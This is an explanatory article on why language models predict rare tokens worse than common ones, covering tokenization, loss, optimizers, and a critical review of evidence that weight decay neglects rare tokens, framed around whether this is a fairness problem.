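# Is it unfair when language models do worse on rare tokens? The arguments and the measurements

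## What is a rare token, and why do language models predict it less well?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large ones. Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to what actually comes next in an enormous body of general text. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

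A token is a piece of text that a language model reads and predicts, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. Some tokens appear billions of times in pre-training, while others appear a few hundred times or never, and models predict these rare tokens less well. Some researchers consider this a fairness problem because they think the names, dialects and languages of minorities are disproportionately made up of rare tokens. Others consider it a statistical fact that harms no one.

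### How text becomes tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, and developers fix its vocabulary before they train the model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, an old compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to splitting words. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the de facto standard.

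The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. If "t" followed by "h" is the most common pair, "th" enters the vocabulary, and a later round may join "th" and "e" into "the". The developers choose how many merges to make, and the finished vocabulary has one entry for each starting character plus one for each merge. The ten models that Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined in *GlitchPatch* have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 entries.

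This process turns frequent words into single tokens but leaves words that seldom appeared in the tokenizer's sample in several pieces, which is known as fragmentation. It also adds some rarely used fragments to the vocabulary. For example, the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model builds "rastructure" as a step toward "Infrastructure" and keeps that fragment as its own token.

A rare token is a token type with few occurrences in the training text. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, and an occurrence is one appearance of it in a text. "The dog saw the cat" has five occurrences but four types, if we ignore capitalization.

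### How uneven the frequencies are

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces the observation to a 1916 publication and says it holds in almost all languages. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed the law exactly, the top ten words would make up 24% of any text. The share is close to that in enwik8, a standard extract from Wikipedia, where the top ten account for over 20% of all occurrences, according to *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026). Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most common words cover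 74.4% of one large web collection and 75.5% of another. They also found that a larger vocabulary increases the frequency imbalance between tokens.

At the other end of the distribution, many vocabulary entries occur rarely or never. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 over WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles containing about 120 million tokens. Only 65,569 of the 128,256 vocabulary entries occurred. They sorted nearly all of these into ten equal groups by frequency. Entries in the bottom group occurred once or twice each, while those in the top group each occurred at least 1,856 times.

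Their examples of rare types include "Teotihuacan" and "toujours". "Toujours" is a very common word in French, and it is rare here only because the articles are in English. A type is rare only relative to a particular body of text, so its count in one collection may be a poor guide to its frequency in another.

Studies also use different cutoffs for rarity. Jaiswal and colleagues count the bottom three groups as rare, which means about 20 occurrences or fewer in WikiText-103. Chung and Kim look at the 20,000 rarest words in their data. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) draw their rarest words from those that appear between once in 6 million and once in 63 million words.

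### Loss and perplexity

Researchers score a prediction by its loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, in units called nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the average loss. One can read it as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01:

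average loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 4.61) / 3 ≈ 2.23 nats, and perplexity = *e*^2.23 ≈ 9.3

The one poor prediction supplies more than two thirds of the total.

Jaiswal and colleagues measured an average loss of 6.67 nats on rare tokens in a standard model of 1 billion parameters (small for a current model), which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 790. Their reported percentages imply a loss of roughly 2.8 nats, or about 1 in 17, for the most common tenth of token types. The gap between rare and common tokens is therefore large, at least in a model of this size.

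Training aims to lower the average loss, and that average runs over occurrences. Chung and Kim write it out as a sum over types:

overall loss = Σ (occurrences of the type / all occurrences) × average loss on the type

Suppose one word makes up 5% of the text and a rare token appears once in 10 million. An improvement of one nat on the word lowers the overall loss by 0.05, while the same improvement on the rare token lowers it by 0.0000001, which is half a million times less. This weighting follows from averaging over text as people wrote it, even if nobody decided that rare tokens matter less. Each rare token carries almost no weight, but their combined weight is substantial, since words outside the 2,500 most common make up a quarter of the text.

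### Why rarity slows learning

Besides the weighting, models predict rare types less well because they get few chances to learn about them. A model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each type in its vocabulary, and many models store two, one for reading the token and one for predicting it. The data can correct the reading vector only at steps where the token is present.

Jaiswal and colleagues extrapolated from the frequencies in WikiText-103 to a training run of 200 billion tokens. A type that occurred once in WikiText-103 would occur about 1,660 times in the run, and the most common type about 1.66 billion times. They present these figures as numbers of updates, which overstates the contrast. Each training batch holds 16,384 tokens, so the most common type would appear more than a hundred times in a single batch, and all those appearances would count toward one update. With only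 about 12 million steps in the whole run, the most common type would still receive several thousand times as many updates as the rare one.

Training also affects a rare type when it is the wrong answer, which is nearly always. To make a prediction, the model computes a vector for the context and compares it with the prediction vector of every type in the vocabulary, giving closer matches a higher probability. Turumtaev (2026), in *Stop Jostling*, gives the example of a text that reads "'Don't Worry Be Happy' by" and continues with "Bobby", for Bobby McFerrin. Training on this text pulls the vector for "Bobby" towards the context and pushes every other vector away from it. The push on "Bob" is useful, since people often credit the song to Bob Marley, but the push on "cat" teaches the model nothing about cats. The push arises because the probabilities must add up to one, so raising one lowers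 the rest. The loss has no separate penalty for wrong answers, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out.

Each push is small because its size is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong token. But a type that is the right answer once in 10 million times receives 9,999,999 pushes for every pull. Turumtaev compared the pushes with the helpful adjustments in a toy model with 800,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. A second set of 65 characters replaced the usual one in 2% of the sentences, to imitate a language with little data. For the 14 rarest of those characters, the pushes were stronger on average. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times higher with the pushes from common-token contexts than without them.

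The pushes have a use, because a model has to learn somehow that "cat" is unlikely in most places. When Turumtaev removed most of them, perplexity on the imitation language rose from 10.65 to 17.30, because many irrelevant characters each kept a little probability. Rescaling the probabilities then brought perplexity down to 9.54, below the original.

The training method also matters. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a deliberately oversimplified model of plain gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting parameters. In this model, the fraction of the distance to the best setting that remains after *t* steps is (1 − απ)^*t*, where α is the step size and π is the frequency of the type. With a step size of 1, a type that makes up 5% of the data has less than 1% of the distance left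 after 100 steps, while a type that makes up 0.01% still has 99% left. Larger steps would not solve this, because they would make training unstable on the most common types.

Some of the lag in learning rare tokens comes from engineering choices rather than from language itself. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on infrequent words, but Adam, a widely used alternative, made progress on words of every frequency. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately, so a parameter with small corrections need not change slowly. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that a newer method, Muon, learns the tail more evenly than Adam does. Another engineering choice that may add to the lag is weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters towards zero.

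### When models learn tokens of different frequency

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tracked the lag directly over more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They recorded the loss on individual token occurrences in text set aside for testing. A model's average loss falls smoothly during training, but the loss on a single occurrence usually stays on a high plateau, drops within a fairly short interval, and then levels off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each drop and took its midpoint as the learning time.

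The drop comes later, on average, for rarer types. This trend holds across the whole range of frequencies, with small local deviations. Some occurrences had not dropped by the end of training. These results fit the mechanisms above and suggest that stopping training early leaves more of the tail on the high plateau.

Wang and colleagues also found late drops for computer code, for text with explicit reasoning, and for tokens that a model can predict only from long context. Their comparison by frequency does not hold these factors fixed, and rare tokens may well be more common in difficult text, so the comparison does not show that frequency alone sets the timing.

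### Rare tokens, rare words and rare facts

Arguments about the tail of the frequency distribution often conflate three things that call for different remedies. One is a rare token, such as "Teotihuacan", which has an entry in Llama 3's vocabulary that is seldom used in English text.

A rare word may contain no rare tokens. "Bhikkhuni", meaning a Buddhist nun, is a rare word in English. A tokenizer with no entry for it will split it into shorter pieces, perhaps "bh", "ikk", "hun" and "i". If these pieces are all common in other words, a count of rare tokens will miss the word. The loss on the word is the sum of the losses on its pieces, which is how Chung and Kim score words that their tokenizer splits.

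A model can give a rare word a low probability and still handle it correctly. White and Arase built pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, using words at different levels of rarity. One pair consists of "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" and the same sentence with "toiled" in place of "lauded". As the words became rarer, all seven pre-trained models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters, gave the grammatical sentences steadily lower probabilities. But the models' accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common words and the rarest. Accuracy fell most clearly where the answer depends on knowing the particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object.

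A rare fact may involve only common words. Every word in "The mayor's brother ran the bakery on Hill Street" is common, but the statement may appear only once in a model's training data, or not at all. Improving how the model handles rare tokens would not supply the missing fact.

### Entries that training hardly touched

The extreme case is a vocabulary entry that almost never appears in the model's training data. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string can be common enough in the first to get an entry but almost absent from the second. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) call such entries under-trained tokens. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", and others are fragments of usernames. Land and Bartolo looked for entries whose vectors seemed unchanged by training, then gave the model repetitive prompts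 that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They confirmed an entry as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. Confirmed entries typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo's comparison of models supports this explanation. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J's training data probably differed more from the text used to build it. Out of 999 candidates in each model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J. They confirmed 10 out of 993 in GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model.

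Tang and colleagues cite reports that such failures still occur in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also describe a model that recognises "fort awesome" as an icon library but mistakes "fortawesome", a single token, for a game about building forts. They report that 12% of vocabulary entries are faulty in one model and 17% in another, but these figures do not measure under-training alone, because they include entries that a model cannot spell or whose letters it cannot count.

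Language models predict rare tokens less well than common ones, and whether this is unfair to anyone may depend on the token. No one is wronged when a model predicts a leftover fragment such as "rastructure" badly, but someone might be when the token is a person's name or an everyday word in a language that the training text barely covers.

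## Does weight decay make models neglect rare tokens?

Developers' training choices cause part of the gap between common and rare tokens. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) argue that one of these choices, weight decay, unfairly makes language models neglect rare tokens, and that developers do not notice because the average loss hardly changes. Weight decay is standard in training, so this criticism would apply to most models in use. Their experiment shows the effect, but on text that the models had largely memorised. There is little evidence from new text, and some of it suggests the opposite.

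### What weight decay does

Weight decay in AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηλ at each training step, in addition to the correction from the data. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the corrections, and λ is the strength of the decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default. Developers originally used weight decay to stop models from fitting the quirks of their training data, but in large-scale pre-training they use it mainly to keep training stable.

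Weight decay can disadvantage rare tokens even though it shrinks all parameters at the same rate. Training constantly restores the parameters that serve common tokens, while parameters that serve only rare tokens get few updates to offset the shrinkage.

### The experiment

Pinto and colleagues trained two sizes of Apple's OpenELM (270 million and 3 billion parameters) and two of Alibaba's Qwen2 (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion). They used 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, or 75,000 in an extended version, and built a tokenizer from the reviews with a vocabulary of 32,005 entries. They varied λ between 0 and 2 and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

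To see what the average loss might hide, they also computed a token-balanced loss, which averages the loss within each token type and then across types:

token-balanced loss = (1 / number of types) × Σ (average loss on the type)

Token-balanced loss gives every type equal weight, however often it occurs. Suppose a text of 100 tokens contains "the" 98 times, with a loss of 0.1 each time, and two rare types once each, with a loss of 5. The average loss is 0.20 and the token-balanced loss is 3.37. If the loss on both rare types rises to 6, the average loss rises by 0.02 and the token-balanced loss by 0.67.

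The main results were as follows:

| Weight decay λ | Average loss | Token-balanced loss | Accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

When weight decay increased from 0 to 1.0, the token-balanced loss rose by 0.097 nats, nearly six times as much as the average loss did. The typical probability of the correct token fell from 95% to 93% when calculated from the average loss, and from 94% to 85% when calculated from the balanced loss.

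Pinto and colleagues also found that as weight decay increased, the models did markedly worse on types that occurred one to three times as the next token, while performance on types that occurred about 20,000 to 59,000 times hardly changed. The models learned rare types more slowly than common ones, and more decay widened that gap. The results varied little between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

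### Why decay might cost rare tokens more

Pinto and colleagues support the experiment with a theory they adapted from work on classifiers whose classes differ greatly in size. They treat each token type as a class and use a simplification called the unconstrained features model. A real network computes a vector for each context from the words in it. In the simplified model there is no network, and each context's vector can be adjusted freely during training, along with one prediction vector for each token type. A penalty of strength λ on the squared lengths of all these vectors stands in for weight decay.

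In this model, training does not learn a type at all if

*n* ≤ (λ*N*)²

where *n* is the number of times the type occurs as the next token and *N* is the total number of examples. (The exact formula has another factor, which is very close to 1.) With 10,000 examples and a decay of 0.001, λ*N* is 10 and the threshold is 100 occurrences. Doubling the decay raises the threshold to 400, so a type with 300 occurrences would go from learned to ignored.

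The square comes from a trade-off between the loss and the penalty. To give a type a higher score where it is the right answer, training has to lengthen its prediction vector and the *n* context vectors that precede it. If training splits the lengthening between them in the way that adds least to the penalty, each unit of score adds λ√*n*. It lowers the loss by at most about *n*/*N*, because only *n* of the *N* examples improve. The reduction in loss exceeds the added penalty only when √*n* is greater than λ*N*, or equivalently when *n* is greater than (λ*N*)².

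Above the threshold, the model learns the type, but its loss is still higher on rarer types and rises faster on them as decay increases. These results describe the best solution to the penalised problem, so Pinto and colleagues conclude that the neglect does not result from poor or unfinished training.

They also draw on minority collapse, a result that Fang and colleagues published in 2021. When classes are very uneven in size, the prediction vectors of the rare classes can merge, and the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart. Pinto and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in language models. Their accuracy figures show no sign of it, since a model that could not tell its rare types apart would make many more mistakes on them than these models did.

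### How far the theory applies to real models

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. The 25,000 reviews, cut to 128 tokens each, supply up to 3.2 million examples. At a decay of 0.1, the formula puts the threshold at about 100 billion occurrences. By that formula the models should have learned nothing, but their accuracy was close to 99%. The λ in the formula is evidently not interchangeable with the λ in AdamW, where the amount of shrinkage also depends on the learning rate.

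The formula also implies that neglect gets worse as the training text grows, because every new example adds a context vector to the penalty while the loss remains an average. With a decay of 0.001, a type must make up more than 1% of the data for the model to learn it when there are 10,000 examples, and more than 10% when there are 100,000. In practice, however, more training text generally helps a model with rare tokens.

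Two of the theory's assumptions fail in ordinary language models. The first is that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has types. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) examined 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found 12 to 34 times as many types as dimensions in the larger text sample. The second is that all contexts with the same next token end up with the same vector. Differences between such contexts made up 79% to 91% of the variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. This makes sense, because "the cat sat on the" and "she parked the car in the" can both be followed by "garage", but the other words likely to follow them are very different.

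In Abrahao's theory, weight decay puts categories with many types at a disadvantage, rather than rare types as such. Names are a likely example of such a category. Suppose two categories of words each occur 10,000 times in total, one with 10 types and the other with 1,000. To raise the score of a whole category, training has to lengthen the prediction vector of every type in it, so the penalty is 100 times larger for the second category. If this is right, categories with more types should have shorter prediction vectors on average, and they did in all 24 of Abrahao's comparisons. However, Abrahao did not train models with different amounts of weight decay, and Adam's scaling might produce the same pattern.

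### The models had memorised the text

The experiment's most serious weakness is that it measures loss only on the training text. Pinto and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with 64 reviews per step, or about 25 passes over the 25,000 reviews. An average loss of 0.051 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.05, which means the models almost always predicted the next token correctly. For comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model from Han and colleagues had a loss of 2.61 on new text, or a perplexity of about 14. The two figures come from different texts and tokenizers, but that can't explain such a large difference. English text can usually continue in several ways, so a model can reach a perplexity of 1.05 only by memorizing its training text.

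These losses are measured on training text, so if a type occurs once in the reviews, its loss measures how well the model remembers one particular sentence. A higher loss then means that the model has memorised that sentence less firmly. Weight decay was originally meant to reduce this kind of memorisation. The model may still use the word just as well in a new sentence, or even better. The extended set of reviews reduces the number of passes to between eight and nine, but those losses are also on training text.

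The effect at ordinary settings is also small. At the default decay of 0.1, the token-balanced loss was 0.070, which is 0.004 higher than with no decay. Most of the increase came between decay values of 0.5 and 1.0.

That small number is not much reassurance about commercial models, because the IMDB experiment barely tests what a decay of 0.1 does in a long run. The total amount of shrinkage also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and Pinto and colleagues used a low learning rate in a short run. At a decay of 0.1, a parameter that received no corrections would have lost only about 2.5% of its size by the end, assuming that the learning rate fell to zero in the usual way. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMoE, a model trained on 5 trillion tokens with the same decay. In that model, vectors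 that received no corrections shrank to a few trillionths of their starting length.

### How much of the text is at stake

Pinto and colleagues' claim that the top 0.01% of tokens make up 95% of the text contradicts their own data. In a vocabulary of 32,005, 0.01% is three types. The three most common types (punctuation marks and "the") occur at most 59,049 times each. If they made up 95% of the text, the whole collection would contain fewer than 190,000 tokens, or about seven per review.

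The paper's plot of cumulative frequency gives a much more plausible picture. The most common types, about 15% of the vocabulary or roughly 4,800 types, make up 95% of the text, and the remaining 27,000 share about 5%. The imbalance is still large, but the paper's description of rare tokens as the majority of the data is true only when counting types, not occurrences.

The paper's fairness claim depends on who uses the rare tokens. Pinto and colleagues write that common tokens often reflect the language of majority groups, but they did not measure this or sort the reviews by author, dialect or background. The two examples of rare tokens in their histogram, "pilgr" and "cron", are fragments of words. The experiment can therefore show a difference between tokens but not whether groups of people are treated differently.

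Later work sometimes omits these limits. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the finding as a general fact about weight decay and rare tokens.

### What happens on new text

To settle this, someone would need to train models with different amounts of weight decay and compare their token-balanced losses on unseen text. No published study appears to have done this, but several experiments come close.

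*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares training with and without weight decay, both on text the model sees once and on text it sees many times. With a single pass over 96 billion tokens, an ordinary language model of 1 billion parameters did not benefit from decay and learned faster without it. With many passes over the same text, removing decay made the loss on new text much worse. The IMDB experiment resembles the second case. Its models without decay had the lowest losses on the reviews they had memorised, but they might well do worst on new ones.

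Han and colleagues make the broader case for more weight decay. They studied plasticity, which is how well a model learns from further training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then trained each further on tasks including mathematics, medical questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

With 20 tokens of pre-training text per parameter, the best weight decay for predicting new text was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, and the best for reasoning tasks after further training was 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, the default decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss on new text, at 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After further training, however, the model with a decay of 0.3 did best on the reasoning tasks, and even the one with 1.0 beat the default. More decay also narrowed the difference between the losses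 on training text and new text in the models where this was measured, which fits the view that decay mostly removes memorisation.

These results show that strong decay can improve a model overall, but they do not refute Pinto and colleagues, who object that overall figures hide poor performance on rare tokens. Han and colleagues did not break down their losses by token frequency, so a model could have improved at mathematics while getting worse at rare names. Two of the reasoning tasks are medical and presumably contain many technical terms, which is mildly encouraging, but the further training would have taught the models some of those terms. Han and colleagues also warn that for very large models with long training runs, a lower loss on new text may matter more than plasticity. Leading commercial models are probably closer to that case.

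The nearest thing to a direct test is tiny and artificial. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) trained a small model on sequences from a known random process with 2,048 token types, so that Kar could compare the model's probabilities with the correct ones. The main finding is that Adam itself can cause models to underestimate rare tokens. Adam divides each correction by a running estimate of the size of recent corrections. This estimate jumps when a rare token appears, which weakens the upward correction for that token. The estimate then fades, so the small downward corrections that follow have more effect.

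At one common setting, training with Adam and no weight decay led to rare tokens being predicted at about a fifteenth of their true frequency in the training data, on average. Adding a decay of 0.1 raised this to about a tenth and lowered the loss on new data from 3.603 to 3.558. Giving Adam a longer memory for past corrections removed nearly all of the bias without any decay. Kar did not report the loss on new data separately for rare tokens, and expects the bias to affect only extremely rare tokens in pre-training, where each step covers millions of tokens. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more decay always hurts rare tokens.

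### Tokens that never appear in training

Weight decay clearly damages tokens that are in the vocabulary but never appear in the training text. In models with separate vectors for reading and predicting a token, weight decay shrinks an absent token's reading vector, and nothing offsets the shrinkage. In models that use one vector for both, the vector stays at a normal length because training still updates it to make the token less likely as a wrong answer.

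Liu and colleagues searched the published weights of 291 models for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose reading vectors had shrunk to a length below one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate vectors and in none of the 101 with shared ones. In OLMoE, whose training text is public, none of the 251 tokens with near-zero vectors appeared in a 364-million-token sample of that text, and every token that did appear had a vector of normal length. This suggests that even a modest number of appearances keeps a reading vector from collapsing, although it does not show that the model predicts the token well.

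The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1. A near-zero vector in the middle of a text does little harm in most models, because they immediately mix in information from earlier tokens. Some newer designs, including Nemotron, do this less directly, and the problem appears when someone trains them further. A single near-zero vector can produce a correction so large that it overflows the computer's number format. A safety rule then scales every correction in that step to zero, without any error message. When Liu and colleagues trained a Nemotron model further on Telugu, this wiped out the learning from about 20% of steps. Telugu has tens of millions of speakers, so this is a more tangible harm than a slightly higher loss on "pilgr". Changing three lines of the training code fixed the problem.

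Developers can also exempt token vectors from weight decay. The developers of OLMo 2 did so because decay made the vectors very small and training less stable (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) points out that the exemption covers only the reading vectors. In small networks trained on Wikipedia, applying decay to those vectors as well raised the loss on new text by 0.04 to 0.06 nats. This is an average over all tokens, so it does not show whether the loss rose most on rare ones. Without decay, however, the reading vectors keep growing, and a model then takes longer to learn a new vocabulary, such as that of another language, unless its developers raise the learning rate to match.

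## Would a perfect model still do worse on rare tokens?

A perfect language model would still have a higher loss on most rare tokens than on common ones. A perfect model gives every possible next token its true probability, which is the share of cases in which that token would follow the same preceding words in unlimited text. When several words could come next, the model has to spread its probability over them, and rare words are usually among the less likely. Raw loss therefore includes both the unpredictability of language and the model's own error, and better training can remove only the error.

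### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose that after certain words, "cat" follows 90% of the time and "lynx" 10%. A perfect model gives exactly those probabilities. Compare it with a model that gives 95% and 5%:

| | Loss on "cat" | Loss on "lynx" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model (90% and 10%) | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| Imperfect model (95% and 5%) | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.346 |
| Difference | −0.054 | 0.693 | 0.021 |

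The perfect model's loss on "lynx" is about 22 times its loss on "cat", even though its probabilities are correct. The imperfect model gives "lynx" half its true probability, but its average loss is 0.346, only slightly above the perfect model's 0.325. Its loss on "cat" is lower than the perfect model's because it overstates the probability of that more common word. The gap between the two words is 2.94 nats in the imperfect model, of which 2.20 would remain in a perfect model. A model could reach equal loss on both words only by getting the probabilities wrong.

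The same split works for any token. Write *p* for the true probability of the token that came next and *q* for the probability the model gave it. The loss on that occurrence is

−ln *q* = −ln *p* + ln(*p* / *q*)

Averaging over all occurrences of a type gives

average loss on the type = average loss under the true distribution + average of ln(*p* / *q*)

The last term is the excess loss, the part that a perfect model would not have. It is 0.693 for "lynx" and −0.054 for "cat". Excess loss can be negative for a single type, but its average over all types, weighted by how often they occur, cannot be negative, because no model can do better on average than the true probabilities. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the overall loss in the same way, into the perfect model's loss, called the entropy of the language, and the average excess, called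 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

A little more algebra shows why a perfect model usually does worse on rare types. If it had no context and knew only how often each type occurs, its loss on a type would be minus the logarithm of that frequency. Context then lowers the loss:

perfect model's loss on a type = −ln(frequency of the type) − information from the context

The information term is the average of ln(*p* / frequency) over the type's occurrences, and it is never negative. Before any context is used, a word that makes up 5% of the text has a loss of 3.0 nats, while one that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a loss of 16.1. To make the two equally predictable, context has to supply 13 more nats for the rare word than for the common one. Sometimes it does: after "The Pyramid of the Sun stands in the ancient Mexican city of", the token "Teotihuacan" is close to certain, however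 rare it is elsewhere.

The rare tokens in Jaiswal and colleagues' study occurred about 20 times or fewer in 120 million, so guessing from frequency alone would have given a loss of at least 15.6 nats. The 1-billion-parameter model's loss was 6.67 nats, so using context lowered it by roughly 9. A perfect model might have lowered it by 10 or 13, but nobody can say without knowing the true probabilities of English. The token-balanced loss that Pinto and colleagues used has the same problem, since it averages the whole loss and not just the excess over a perfect model's loss.

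### Measuring the error in an artificial language

One way around the problem is to use a language whose probabilities are known. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and then treated that model as the language. Whatever it generated counted as correct text, and the researchers could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They trained new models on a million generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each sentence *x* they calculated

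error(*x*) = log *p*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)

where *p*<sub>M</sub> is the new model's probability and *p*<sub>L</sub> is the true one. This is excess loss with the sign reversed, added up over the whole sentence, so a negative value means that the model underestimates the sentence.

The models underestimated the probability of most sentences. This is not surprising, because any imperfect model must have a negative average error on sentences drawn from the language, for the reason given above. It is more informative that they underestimated rarer sentences by more. A perfect model would have had zero error at every level of rarity, so this part of the gap came from the models' errors.

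After about five passes over the training data, a medium-sized GPT-2 gave its training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, whether they were rare or not. On new sentences, however, the error remained, as did the difference between rare and less rare ones. Low loss on memorised text is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats rare text in general, which is another reason to be cautious about the weight decay experiment on film reviews.

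LeBrun and colleagues also trained models on 30 million sentences, drawing a fresh batch of 500,000 for each of 60 rounds. The extra data reduced the errors at first, but they then levelled off, and the models still underestimated the probability of rare sentences. The medium model's perplexity on new sentences fell from 25.4 to 21.6, and a larger GPT-2 reached only 21.3.

If the models gave real sentences too little probability, they must have given something else too much. Unlike in the cat and lynx example, the researchers did not find that the models overestimated the most common sentences. They then made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and found that the models overestimated the garbled results. In this experiment, at least, unusual but well-formed sentences lost probability to nonsense.

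LeBrun and colleagues measured the rarity of whole sentences, so their results are limited evidence about rare tokens. In one of their artificial languages, a sentence of ordinary words about using some ideas "to transform my life" had a log probability of −53.1, while the two-word fragment "anticipating experience" had −21.7. Longer sentences are rarer, and they also give a model more chances to make errors. To test whether these accumulated errors explained the result, the researchers multiplied the average error per token by sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate, so accumulation is not the whole explanation. However, the researchers did not report errors for rare and common tokens separately.

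The models were also on the scale of GPT-2, with the smallest at about 110 million parameters. Current models are far larger and train on far more text, so their errors may well be smaller. But the researchers acknowledge that real English is probably harder to learn than text generated by a model of the same design as those tested.

### What later tests add

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment at the scale of current models. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) uses a similar method with simpler artificial languages, in which each token depends only on the few before it. It scores transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by their KL divergence from the true probabilities, which gives a single figure for the whole language rather than one for each level of rarity.

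Kar trained a small model on sequences from a known random process, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the loss was unavoidable. Subtracting the reported KL divergence from the loss on new data gives about 3.37 nats, the loss a perfect model would have had. Plain gradient descent with momentum exceeded this by 0.094 nats, or 3% of its total loss. Adam, at the setting that made it underestimate rare tokens, exceeded it by 0.228 nats, or 6%. Nearly all of the loss was therefore unavoidable, even in a model that gave rare tokens a small fraction of their true frequency. Common tokens did gain a little here, with those expected at least once per batch receiving about 4% more than their actual frequency. Kar did not work out how much of the excess loss came from rare tokens, and the proportions could be quite different in real text.

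Excess loss on rare material also depends on how much a model can store. Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on synthetic facts about individuals, who appeared at very different frequencies. Small models reduced their loss only on the most frequent facts. As model size increased, the loss fell on one frequency group after another, levelling off near its minimum for each. Small models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency even with sufficient training, but larger models could learn them. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) mathematically derives a similar dependence on size for a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one through a bottleneck of limited width. The model's excess loss depends on that width, the vocabulary size and how uneven the token frequencies are.

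Evidence also comes from natural text. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) found that larger models predict rare words more accurately. The lowest possible loss on a text is the same for every model, so any improvement must reduce excess loss, which is the loss above that minimum. Small models therefore had at least that much excess loss on rare words, even though the minimum is unknown.

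Another approach is to use people's predictions in place of the true probabilities. In a cloze test, people read the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word, and the share who give a word serves as its probability. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, found that models underestimated the probability of people's answers overall, ranked the most popular answers too low and ranked rare ones too high. Larger models trained for longer usually matched people more closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also reports that models rank likely human answers too low, with a correlation of 0.48 between the models' rankings and people's.

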